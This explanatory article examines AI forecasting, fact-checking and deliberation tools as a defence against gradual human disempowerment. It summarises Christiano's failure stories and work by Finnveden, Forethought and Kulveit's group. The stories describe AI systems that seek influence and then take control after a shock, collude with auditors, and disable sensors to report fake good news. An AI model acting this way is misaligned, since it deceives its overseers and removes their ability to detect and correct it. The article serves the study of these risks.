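# AI tools for forecasting, sense-making and deliberation as a defence against gradual loss of human understanding

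## Failure stories in which people slowly stop understanding the world

AI tools for forecasting, sense-making and deliberation are software that people build to improve their own or a whole society's beliefs and judgement. Forecasting tools estimate how likely future events are. Sense-making tools check claims, trace their sources, add context or summarise evidence. Deliberation tools help groups state their views, find common ground and reach decisions. All of these are commonly called epistemic tools. Their builders hope to strengthen collective epistemics, the processes by which a society finds out what is true, decides whom to trust and shares what it knows.

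Some AI safety researchers see such tools as a defence against a slow catastrophe, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of running companies, police forces and governments, people understand less and less of that work, and eventually nobody can correct its course. In the more familiar scenario, a single powerful machine surprises its makers and takes over. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the slow version in a March 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*. Later writers on the subject keep returning to the post, including, in 2025, readers of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper.

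Christiano defines alignment narrowly in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He considers an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, a property he also calls intent alignment. The definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill, so a system that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them counts as aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, since nobody can yet say exactly what "trying" means for a machine or how to determine what a person wants. *What failure looks like* describes what he expects if people deploy powerful AI without first achieving intent alignment.

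### Getting what you measure

Part I of the post starts from the difference between goals whose results can be measured soon and goals whose results can't. Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would persuade him. Both methods need only a result that someone can measure soon. But when the goal is to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Trial and error alone is therefore not enough, and the helper has to understand why the advice is good.

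Christiano gives several such pairs. Reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live a good life. The most important pair for epistemic tools is persuading someone versus helping them find out what is true, which Christiano thanks the computer engineer Wei Dai for clarifying. A developer who trains a system on how often its users change their minds will get one that persuades, and the score will be the same whether users moved towards the truth or away from it.

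People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning widens this gap because it lets people test huge numbers of strategies and search huge spaces of possible actions. People who think and argue about the future they want still have considerable power to steer events. Christiano expects that power to shrink relative to forms of reasoning developed through trial and error, until optimisation for measurable goals determines society's direction.

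In one failure story, people try to direct powerful AI using proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Profit stands in for the value a company gives its customers, and a low number of complaints stands in for safe streets. These proxies work for a while, then stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Companies find that manipulating consumers and capturing regulators pays better than serving customers. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and by hiding their own failures. Investors still own shares in increasingly profitable firms, but when they try to use their money to affect the world, their advisers only convince them that they have done so. Legislation comes to look as though it solves problems, and the easiest way to create that appearance is to weaken the public's ability to notice problems.

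At first, people recognise the failures, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses, and these repairs work for a time. But as the system grows more complex, designing repairs becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people use trial and error for that too. The repair process then also pursues something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period. Eventually, millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals collectively resist large attempts at reform.

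In the outcome Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People get richer for a while. The forces that take control away from them resemble familiar corporate lobbying. Well-informed people can argue in good faith that the AI systems' goals are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Much of the public senses that something is wrong but doesn't know what to demand. A state that slows its adoption of AI falls behind economically and militarily.

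In Part II of the post, the danger comes instead from systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training may produce them by accident, since performing well in training would help such a system gain influence. They behave usefully until a shock such as a war or a cyberattack gives them an opening, and then people quickly lose control. Christiano adds that automated "immune systems" against them would face the same pressures. The failure in Part I doesn't require systems that seek influence, only systems that pursue the poor targets people set for them.

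Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, points out that the post says little about why people could not simply take their influence back, and he gives five reasons. Whoever gives up AI loses ground to competitors who keep it. Firms that profit from the arrangement lobby against changing it. People honestly disagree about whether there is a problem, because every indicator looks good. Society comes to depend on AI and closes the schools where humans would have learned to do without it. Finally, the AI systems resist changes that would lower their scores. Honest disagreement is the reason that concerns collective epistemics most directly, and several of the others would persist even if people fully understood their situation.

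Clarke is also unsure how bad the final state would be. He considers outcomes ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's that still falls short of what humanity could have had. In the better world, people corrected the proxies along the way, and the proxies came to capture much of what people value. He reads Christiano as holding a middle view, in which human values survive as one force among many and not an especially strong one.

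### A proxy in numbers

A small illustrative calculation makes the idea of a proxy more exact. Suppose someone must choose one of 1,000 options. They can't see each option's true value, only a proxy score equal to the true value plus an independent error, so they choose the option with the highest score. The values and errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and the values have a standard deviation of 1.

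How much of a high score is real depends on the share of the variance that comes from true value:

expected true value = proxy score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner scores about 4.6 on average. Its expected true value is half that, about 2.3. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the winner scores about 10.3, but its expected true value is only a tenth of that, about 1.0. Someone who could see true value directly would get 3.24 on average. The table also shows the results for a million options.

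| Standard deviation of the error | Options searched | Winner's proxy score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

With the noisy proxy, searching a thousand times as many options adds about 5 points to the score but only half a point to the true value. Anyone who watches only the scores will think things are going very well. In this model more searching always raises the true value, so the example is much milder than Christiano's story, where pursuing the proxy eventually does harm.

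*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies language models optimised against a learned proxy for a reference reward, which is treated as the true reward. It gives a more general form of the formula above, which also implies that with this kind of error alone, true reward must keep rising along with the proxy. In the experiments, true reward did not keep rising, so either the noise was of a more harmful kind than the formula assumes or some other mechanism was involved.

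Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the severity of the problem depends heavily on how common very large errors are. If the errors are normally distributed, the proxy loses its usefulness only slowly as selection gets stricter. If they follow a power law, which makes enormous errors far more common, the top options tend to score highly because of error, and the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal. By the paper's estimate, safely selecting the top 1% of candidates then requires a correlation of 0.99995 between proxy and goal, far above the roughly 0.71 and 0.32 in the illustration.

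*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sorts the outcomes into a benign regime where optimising the proxy stays useful, a weak one where it becomes useless and a strong one where it does damage. The assumption that error is independent of true value seems to matter less. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it and find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect as long as extreme values of both goal and error are rare. They also construct a case where extreme errors are common and further optimisation backfires.

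A bigger omission is that the optimiser in the illustration cannot change the measurement. The errors exist before the search begins, and the search only finds them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the illustration covers only the one they call regressional, where the proxy is a noisy version of the goal. Their adversarial mechanism is closer to Christiano's concern. A police department that decides which crimes to record can lower its reported crime rate by leaving some out, without searching through 1,000 policing strategies for the best one.

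Clarke gives the real example of CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' promotion and pay. By his account, it made cities much safer at first but then led to widespread under-reporting. For one year in New York, reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke argued that people eventually found out because human institutions are fairly easy to inspect, and that similar problems with machine learning systems would be harder to detect. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed this in the comments on the post. He thinks machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual officials with AI need not make an institution more opaque, though replacing a whole institution with one system probably would. Clarke accepted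 much of the point but suspected that competition would favour designs that are harder for people to understand.

### When AI explains AI

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is about corrupted measurement. The failure is "outer" because the machines keep doing what their training rewarded, which is making things look good to human judges with plenty of instruments, and that turns out to be the wrong target.

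Early on, AI systems run factories and building sites, invest money based on audits written by other AI systems, and advise the US defence department on what to buy. People can still follow all this. Later, nobody can explain why one robot design is better than another, and the case for an investment rests on alien-sounding claims about the economy six months ahead. So people judge by results, and they see that shareholders get their money and the cities stay safe in war games.

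Some of the systems' results are fake. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy has also corrupted the communications, so everything looks fine from outside. People respond to each failure by penalising systems for frauds discovered later, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors, and these corrections work. Christiano deliberately makes this society more competent than he expects the real one to be.

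Meanwhile, people understand less and less of the world around them. Chief executives mostly decide what to delegate, and they can talk about their own firms only because AI assistants supply the talking points. Academics study AI-designed machines the way biologists study organisms. Everyone has superb AI tutors and is better educated than before, but human understanding grows very slowly compared with the automated economy that the tutors have to explain.

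For a time, AI watchdogs can explain to people why a development should frighten them, and real reforms follow. But a system trained to find scary stories will always find some, and the public slowly loses the ability to tell which are true. When people investigate, some AI auditors report no problem, while those trained to be more sceptical always report one but cannot demonstrate it in a way a human would understand. Eventually machines disable the sensors and replace the records with images of good news, so every means of detecting trouble fails without any report showing it, and people end up dead or powerless.

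In Christiano's account, better sensors would not have saved people. Any sensor that AI systems design is judged by some metric people already have. Real improvement depends on a person anticipating a new kind of problem or recognising a true warning, and by the end that process is hopelessly slow.

Christiano's story is a challenge for anyone who wants to build epistemic tools, because it includes many of them, and the tutors and watchdogs help only until people can no longer assess what they are hearing. He assumes this collapse and offers no evidence that it must happen. In the story, alignment is harder than he expects, society copes better, and the outcome is worse, and he puts it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each count. He also leaves out the large AI-assisted alignment effort that he thinks would be under way in such a world.

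### Why the stories take years

Both stories assume a slow takeoff, in which AI progress is spread over years and the technology is widely used throughout. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contrasts two of the several meanings of "slow". For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days. Christiano proposes an economic test: world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so a takeoff can be slow by his definition and still feel frantic. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually but remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it transforms everything, so that output would jump late. The failure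 stories depend on the years in which people live and work with AI, whatever happens to output.

The plots depend on those years because institutions have to adopt a proxy and rely on it before it can mislead them, several rounds of repair have to succeed before one fails, and human understanding needs time to fall out of use. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano observes that someone who deploys an AI system today often has to understand its field quite well, and that the work of deploying it could also be automated. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the familiar picture of sudden conquest, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI laboratory.

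Christiano guesses that it would take 3 to 30 years to get from a "kind-of-weird" world to the other side of the transition, and he centres the 2021 story on the 3-year case. He writes that a much slower takeoff would make the story significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. The story therefore requires a transition long enough for people to become dependent on AI but too short for their understanding to catch up.

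How likely these failures are remains a matter of judgement. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (2019), a sceptical reply to Part I, shows that Part I depends on machine learning favouring easily measured goals much more strongly than people and human institutions already do. Christiano argues for that claim from the nature of large-scale search but does not measure it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that alignment failure in general makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds.

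Researchers disagree widely about how likely these failures are compared with other AI catastrophes. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers whom the organisers approached in August 2020. Respondents estimated the probability of each of five scenarios, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. Two of the scenarios were Part I and Part II of *What failure looks like*, and the others were hostile superintelligence, war and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds of a fair die).

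## The argument that tools for understanding are safety work

If the danger is a slow one like those in Christiano's stories, epistemic tools might help to prevent it. The case for counting work on them as AI safety work, alongside research on the AI systems themselves, depends on six premises:

1. The danger is a gradual loss of people's ability to see where society is heading and to correct its course.
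2. People who understood their situation better would be able to act on it.
3. AI tools can supply that understanding.
4. People who use the tools keep their own judgement.
5. People can trust the tools.
6. Deliberate work brings the tools sooner than the market would.

Premise 1 is about the danger, premises 2 to 5 are about whether the tools would reduce it, and premise 6 is about whether anyone needs to make a special effort to build them. If companies seeking profit would build equally good tools equally soon, the tools might still protect people, but someone who wanted to reduce risk would do more good by working on something else.

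Most of the support for premise 1 comes from failure stories like Christiano's, which are conjectures about the future. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger more broadly, as the risk that advances in AI could harm humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

### What a sudden danger would change

If instead one AI system leaps ahead in days or weeks and seizes control, premise 1 is false. Premise 2 also fails once the takeover has begun, because nobody has time to use what they learn. Premise 2 can still hold before then, since a government that correctly expected a takeover could stop the project that would cause it.

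If AI advanced in a sudden leap over a few weeks, the tools would have a harder job. They would have to warn correctly of an event without precedent while running on the weaker AI that existed before the leap. Trust would matter more too, because a system that planned to take over would have a reason to mislead people about its plans, and the tool might run on that system. Whether users kept their own judgement would matter much less, because people don't lose the habit of thinking for themselves in a few weeks, and an official who followed a sound warning without understanding it could still stop the project. Deliberate work could still get the tools built sooner, but they would help only if people had them before the leap.

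The original argument therefore fails when the danger is sudden, but a narrower one remains, that tools can help people recognise the danger in advance and decide not to create it. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this narrower argument to an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. The post describes AI advisers, powerful but not superhuman, that run simulations and analyse policies for decision-makers. In this scenario, if an uncontrolled explosion were likely, advisers that reasoned well would notice and advise against it, and people could coordinate on following the advice.

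The author calls this a "fake story" and lists several ways it could go wrong. AI companies have an incentive to train their models not to express worries about AI development. Models may tell users what they want to hear. Different groups may also follow advice from different models, so that some hold back while others race ahead.

### Finnveden's case from avoidable mistakes

Lukas Finnveden gave one of the two fullest statements of the argument in *Project ideas: Epistemics* (January 2024) and *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024), two essays on the website of the research organisation Forethought.

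Finnveden observes that hardly any powerful people want AI to take over or humanity to die out. He infers that most of the risk comes from "unforced errors", in which people underestimate a danger and go ahead. He writes that his own probability of AI takeover would more than halve if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) He also worries about races whose participants see the gap between winning and losing as similar in size to the gap between losing and an AI takeover. But he is fairly optimistic that countries would find a way to stop such a race if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at 20% or more.

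Finnveden doesn't derive the halving or give the probability he starts from, and the halving isn't an estimate of what a tool would achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of takeover is 20% and that well-calibrated beliefs would cut it to 10%. A project with a one-in-ten chance of producing such beliefs would lower the risk by 1 percentage point on average, and a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance would lower it by 0.01 percentage points. Even this calculation may overstate the tools' effect, because a world whose leaders judged the risk well would probably also have clearer evidence or more careful institutions, which would make takeover less likely whatever tools people used.

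The essays also argue from path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. People with poor methods of finding the truth can't easily tell which methods would be better, so a bad start can persist. An institution may need years to earn a reputation for accuracy, which is a reason to found it early. People may also ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and so lose the chance to discover that some are correct.

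A subtler reason is that people on opposing sides of many controversial questions might agree now to give AI-based methods weight, because nobody yet knows which side the methods will support. Once the answers are known, the losing side will have a motive to call the methods unreliable. Finnveden suggests using this period to set up a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to advise on policy. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States created in the 1970s so that Congress would depend less on the president's budget staff.

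Finnveden considers the arguments from path dependence less solid than the argument that accurate beliefs matter. A later article by Forethought adds two AI-specific mechanisms for path dependence. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can carry over, and early products shape what users expect and will pay for. Forethought also describes opposing forces. When deception spreads, people grow suspicious and find new ways to check claims, though they may adapt too slowly to keep up with AI. Forethought hopes that tools for understanding events could help people avoid gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. But it concedes that even the best tools may not let people keep up if technology advances fast enough.

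### Understanding and building

Even if AI improves quickly at everything, people might influence which abilities improve first. Finnveden wants AI to become more useful for understanding the world relative to its usefulness for building new technologies. He counts work such as forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and work such as coding, AI research, biological research and robotics as building. He suspects, but is not confident, that a shift towards understanding would reduce the risk of accidents and misuse.

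The proposal makes sense only if someone can improve understanding without improving technical ability equally. Finnveden gives four reasons to think this is possible. Engineers usually find out quickly whether something works, while a strategist may wait years or never find out. Precise mathematical models help more with technology than with strategy. Technical problems divide more easily into specialised parts, while understanding a political situation means combining messy information from many fields. Political bias hinders understanding more than it hinders technical work. He grants that all four have exceptions.

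This difference in feedback is related to Christiano's story about measurable goals. Finnveden writes that it is easier to check that a company has built a powerful technology than to check a forecast of whether releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. He thinks that even without an AI takeover, people might end up able to use AI's full abilities only for goals that are easy to measure.

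The January essay describes another gradual danger. Until now, groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If people hand all their decisions to AI, their own beliefs could become much less accurate without them losing any power. Finnveden doesn't know how much this pressure to be accurate has mattered in the past, but he finds it hard to rule out that it has been important.

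His main argument doesn't depend on the danger being gradual. Good advice could also stop someone from mistakenly deploying a system that would suddenly take over. The argument relies most on premise 2, since it assumes that people who recognise a danger will usually avoid it, and on premise 3, since AI has to provide the advice. He wants people to work towards making premise 5 true by publishing how AI systems reach their results and having independent evaluators test the systems' truthfulness. Premise 4 matters less to him, because a leader who follows accurate advice without understanding it avoids the mistake as surely as one who does.

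### The case for putting protection first

The other full statement is Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Forethought published in March of that year. It concerns existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and proposes three clusters of AI applications:

| Cluster | Examples | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
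| Epistemic | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophical questions | People identify challenges and possible responses |
| Coordination | Negotiation, checking that parties keep a treaty, inspections that protect secrets | Groups agree on a response and keep to it |
| Risk-targeted | Automated safety research, information security, pandemic monitoring | Specialists carry out the response |

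Many of these applications don't depend on the public's understanding. A screening system that stops someone from ordering the ingredients for a new virus works whether or not citizens know it exists. The paper's overall argument therefore needs premise 6 and, for any system that people rely on, premise 5. Premises 2 and 3 matter mainly for its epistemic cluster. The paper hardly discusses whether users keep their judgement. Its argument doesn't need premise 1, because the dangers it covers include power-seeking AI, pandemics and races between AI developers.

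Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should make such applications a focus now, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the applications become important. They expect this work to direct far more intellectual labour than ordinary technical research does. They also think many people could pursue it in parallel, whereas political work often means competing for a few influential positions. They show no calculation behind the 30%. The figure also covers all three clusters, so someone could accept it and still want most of those people to automate alignment research rather than build tools for public understanding.

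*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article by Zershaaneh Qureshi (2025) for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, draws heavily on the paper but recommends a smaller effort. Qureshi would like perhaps a few hundred more people to enter the area. There are few established jobs, nobody knows which projects will be most useful, and some could do harm. Qureshi notes that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic and that 80,000 Hours may be underrating the work.

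All of these authors favour a form of differential development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt place their proposal within this older idea and relate it to "def/acc", a programme for accelerating technologies that defend society. They separate work on particular applications from work on the underlying designs of AI. An example of design work is promoting AI agents that reason in readable text over agents trained as a single opaque system. Changing the design could have a longer-lasting effect, since later developers build on existing foundations, but it might also mean competing with very rich companies.

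Differential development could also mean slowing dangerous technologies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up protective ones because one group can do it without anyone's permission. A delay requires agreement from many developers, any one of whom can make the breakthrough alone. Efforts to delay a technology also create opponents, while almost everyone welcomes a useful new tool. Qureshi agrees that speeding up is often easier but sees room for regulation or a pause alongside it.

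Whether a tool reduces risk depends partly on who uses it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small clique gain power and keep it. Qureshi sees a similar danger in forecasting, since a group with much better forecasts than its rivals might use them to seize power. The article argues in reply that harmful decisions come more often from misunderstanding and failed cooperation than from malice, so better tools should prevent more harm than they cause. As Qureshi says, this is a generalisation about people, and it may not hold for a particular tool. The article therefore recommends giving many institutions access, so that no single group gains a dangerous lead.

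### When a few months matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine deliberate work bringing an important application forward by decades. They think the gain might be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, but could be many months or even years for those that are less profitable or harder to envision. They argue that small gains can still matter when AI is advancing quickly, because a few months may determine whether a protective capability arrives before or after the danger it counters.

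Suppose a danger arrives in month 24 and its remedy in month 27, which leaves people unprotected for three months. A six-month speed-up would bring the remedy forward to month 21, three months ahead of the danger. A two-month speed-up would bring it only to month 25, so the danger would still come first. The order reverses only if

speed-up of the remedy − speed-up of the danger > date of the remedy − date of the danger

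where both dates are the ones expected without the extra work. The middle term matters because work on a remedy may also hasten the danger. The table adds this and two other complications, with invented numbers.

| What happens | Remedy in use | Danger arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | Month 27 | Month 24 | Danger first by 3 months |
| Two-month speed-up | Month 25 | Month 24 | Danger first by 1 month |
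| Six-month speed-up | Month 21 | Month 24 | Remedy first by 3 months |
| Six-month speed-up, but companies do less themselves, which costs 3 months | Month 24 | Month 24 | Same month |
| Six-month speed-up, but people take 4 months to adopt the tool | Month 25 | Month 24 | Danger first by 1 month |
| Six-month speed-up that also hastens the danger by 4 months | Month 21 | Month 20 | Danger first by 1 month |

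In practice nobody knows when the danger or the remedy will arrive. Suppose someone thinks the remedy could arrive anywhere from 24 months before the danger to 24 months after it, with every gap equally likely. A six-month speed-up changes which comes first only if the remedy would otherwise have arrived up to six months after the danger, and the chance of that is 6 in 48, or about 13%. For a two-month speed-up, the chance is about 4%. Small speed-ups are therefore worth something even when the dates are unknown, but they usually don't change the order.

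The example fits a danger that arrives at a particular moment, such as the release of a system that can design weapons. It fits premise 1 less well, because a gradual loss of understanding has no such moment. In the gradual case, a two-month speed-up gives people two more months of better information while they can still use it. The benefit could be modest or large, depending on how strongly good judgement now leads to better judgement later. Finnveden's argument from path dependence therefore matters more to the gradual case than the argument about reversing the order does.

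### Whether companies would build the tools anyway

AI companies already compete to make models that reason well, and many businesses would pay for better forecasts. Qureshi accepts that this commercial demand reduces the difference anyone else can make, but argues that outsiders can look for gaps in the market. Traders will pay for tools that predict prices, but far fewer customers will pay for forecasts on other subjects or for help with ethical reasoning. A project that a company later overtakes may still have attracted investment or taught people something that helps the next tool arrive sooner.

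Qureshi also points to delays between being able to build something and using it. According to the article, researchers had proven the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but COVID-19 vaccines using it arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example makes long delays credible, but it is weaker evidence that a small group of outsiders could have shortened this one, and the article doesn't estimate by how much.

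Another danger is that if a charity builds a tool, companies that would have built it will invest elsewhere, and the tool's progress will return to its former path. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that the temporary gain could come at a crucial time. They also suggest showing that a neglected tool is valuable, so that companies add their own investment.

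Finnveden's best examples involve work that someone can't just do later with more money. One is training a model on text in chronological order, so that it can practise forecasting past events before the outcomes appear in its training data. A developer has to commit to that order before an expensive training run begins, and will probably want smaller trials first. Another is testing which arguments and kinds of AI help lead people towards the truth. Researchers may be able to build a model without any information about the past three years, but human volunteers already know about those years, so testing them on real forecasts means asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes.

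### The bitter lesson

"The bitter lesson" is the AI researcher Rich Sutton's name for how AI methods that encode human expertise have often done well at first and then lost to general methods that use more computing power. An epistemic tool built from hand-written steps might likewise become obsolete when the next model can do the whole task unaided. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of machine translation, where deep learning replaced earlier systems.

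Finnveden expects much short-term work to stop mattering after a couple of years. He advises people to choose projects that benefit from more computing power and to avoid problems that industry already has strong reasons to solve, such as making AI agents generally more capable. He would have AI systems write large numbers of forecasting questions, answer them and later check the results, because the supply of training data would then grow with the available computing power. He also values demonstrations that soon become outdated, since they might persuade AI companies and governments to prepare for much better advice. But he is unsure the demonstrations would persuade them, because people may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is.

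Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt rely less on durability. They recommend good datasets over software tailored to one model because datasets are more likely to remain useful. But they would also accept an improvement that the next generation of models makes obsolete, if it helps during a critical period. This requires the builder to guess when that period will be, and a shorter-lived improvement requires a more accurate guess.

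Automation strengthens the objection. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI takes over research and development, anyone willing to spend enough computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. That seems to make it less important to build a particular tool today and more important to persuade companies and governments to spend computing power on such tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt already include this kind of persuasion among their strategies, along with preparing institutions to adopt the tools. Adoption may be the better target, because new models can quickly make old software redundant, while ministries change their habits more slowly.

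### The risk of speeding up AI in general

Work on helpful tools might also make dangerous AI arrive sooner, by producing new methods or attracting money. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt distinguish applications by how close they are to the main line of AI research. A negotiation tool, which is some distance from it, might speed up AI progress by adding to the excitement around AI, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. They expect the net effect to be very small. For an application that could speed up AI itself, such as automated research, they would weigh the benefit of having it earlier against the value of the preparation time lost.

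Qureshi adds that any extra excitement is tiny beside the billions of dollars already going into AI, but treats forecasting as a harder case. A system that predicts well may also plan well, and AI that plans well could help to disempower people. Fact-checking seems much safer to Qureshi. The objections about markets and speed therefore both apply most strongly to the projects closest to what AI companies already want to build. Both apply more to forecasting than to fact-checking, at least where forecasting helps traders or improves planning.

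Finnveden tries to avoid the problem by separating two ways of getting better advice. Developers can give a model new abilities or draw out abilities it already has. He prefers the second because a hostile model could use its hidden abilities in a takeover whether or not people had access to them. Drawing them out shows people how dangerous the model is and lets them use those abilities to supervise AI. The two approaches can overlap, and he expects work on forecasting and strategy to do some of both.

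Wei Dai raised a more basic difficulty in a comment on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*. Current AI needs far more data than people do, so it excels at games, mathematics and coding, where data or feedback is plentiful, and lags in philosophy and long-range strategy, where both are scarce. Good advice on philosophy and strategy might require AI that can learn from much less data, and such an AI would be more capable at everything. Dai asked whether anyone could achieve good epistemics in these fields without that general advance in capability.

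The post's author agreed that something would have to change and suggested two options. People could invest heavily in collecting examples of good reasoning about unclear questions and feedback on them, or they could build software and procedures around existing models to elicit better reasoning. The author had no ready examples of such data collection but hoped that a competition then under way would produce prototypes of the procedures.

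## Whether better understanding would let people change course

Even a perfect forecast helps only people who can act on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues support much of premise 1, that the danger is a gradual loss of understanding and control, but give reasons to doubt premise 2, that people who understood their situation better could act on it. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system seeks power.

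### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call institutions aligned to the extent that they give people what they want, and consider today's institutions fairly well aligned. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also need people, because until now nobody could run a factory, a church or an army without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need probably matters more than votes or boycotts, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

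In the United States, payments for labour have been about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because one counts income and the other counts spending. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers earn that money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money reaches ordinary customers, and a strike no longer stops production. Firms would hand over decisions as well as tasks, since a company that checks everything its AI does would lose to one that doesn't. Expectations speed up the change, because someone who thinks AI will soon do a job has less reason to spend years learning it. Fewer people can then do the job, which makes automation more necessary.

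Ideas and customs have also needed people to carry them on. A movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AI that writes, recommends and consumes content could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when a volatile personality calling itself Sydney surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

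States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need helped to spread public schooling and political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. AI could supply revenue, surveillance and force instead. Researchers have compared such a state to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, uses the same comparison to argue that legislators should pass the tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

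*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is more reassuring and expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but they worry that politicians will rely on AI to propose, draft and explain laws, while the state loses little by ignoring voters.

A healthy institution may be able to restrain a failing one, as states regulate markets, but a failing institution can also weaken a healthy one. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can pay for lobbying and advertising that favour replacement. Solving a problem in one institution can also create a problem in another. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, nobody starves, but citizens lose their economic power over the government and come to depend on it. The incentive to hand work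 to AI exists in the economy, culture and the state at the same time, so all three may weaken together.

This account fits premise 1 only partly. People do lose some understanding, for instance when AI drafts laws too complex for anyone to follow unaided, but mostly they lose leverage. The loss also has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower anyone, since people may keep the right to overrule it, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They want separate evidence for each step from delegation to irreversible disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues support these steps mostly with proposed mechanisms and historical comparisons.

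### When everyone knows and nobody stops

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and agree to stop it, because pressure on the economy, culture or the state spreads to the others. They also argue that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their place to those who don't.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an economic version of this problem in which every firm has full information. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages. But workers are also customers, so total spending falls when they lose their income. The firm keeps the whole saving and shares the lost sales with its competitors. In the simplest case, with two firms and no technical obstacles, the effect on a firm that automates completely is

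change in profit = saving on wages − half the sales lost through its own layoffs

and its rival loses the other half of those sales.

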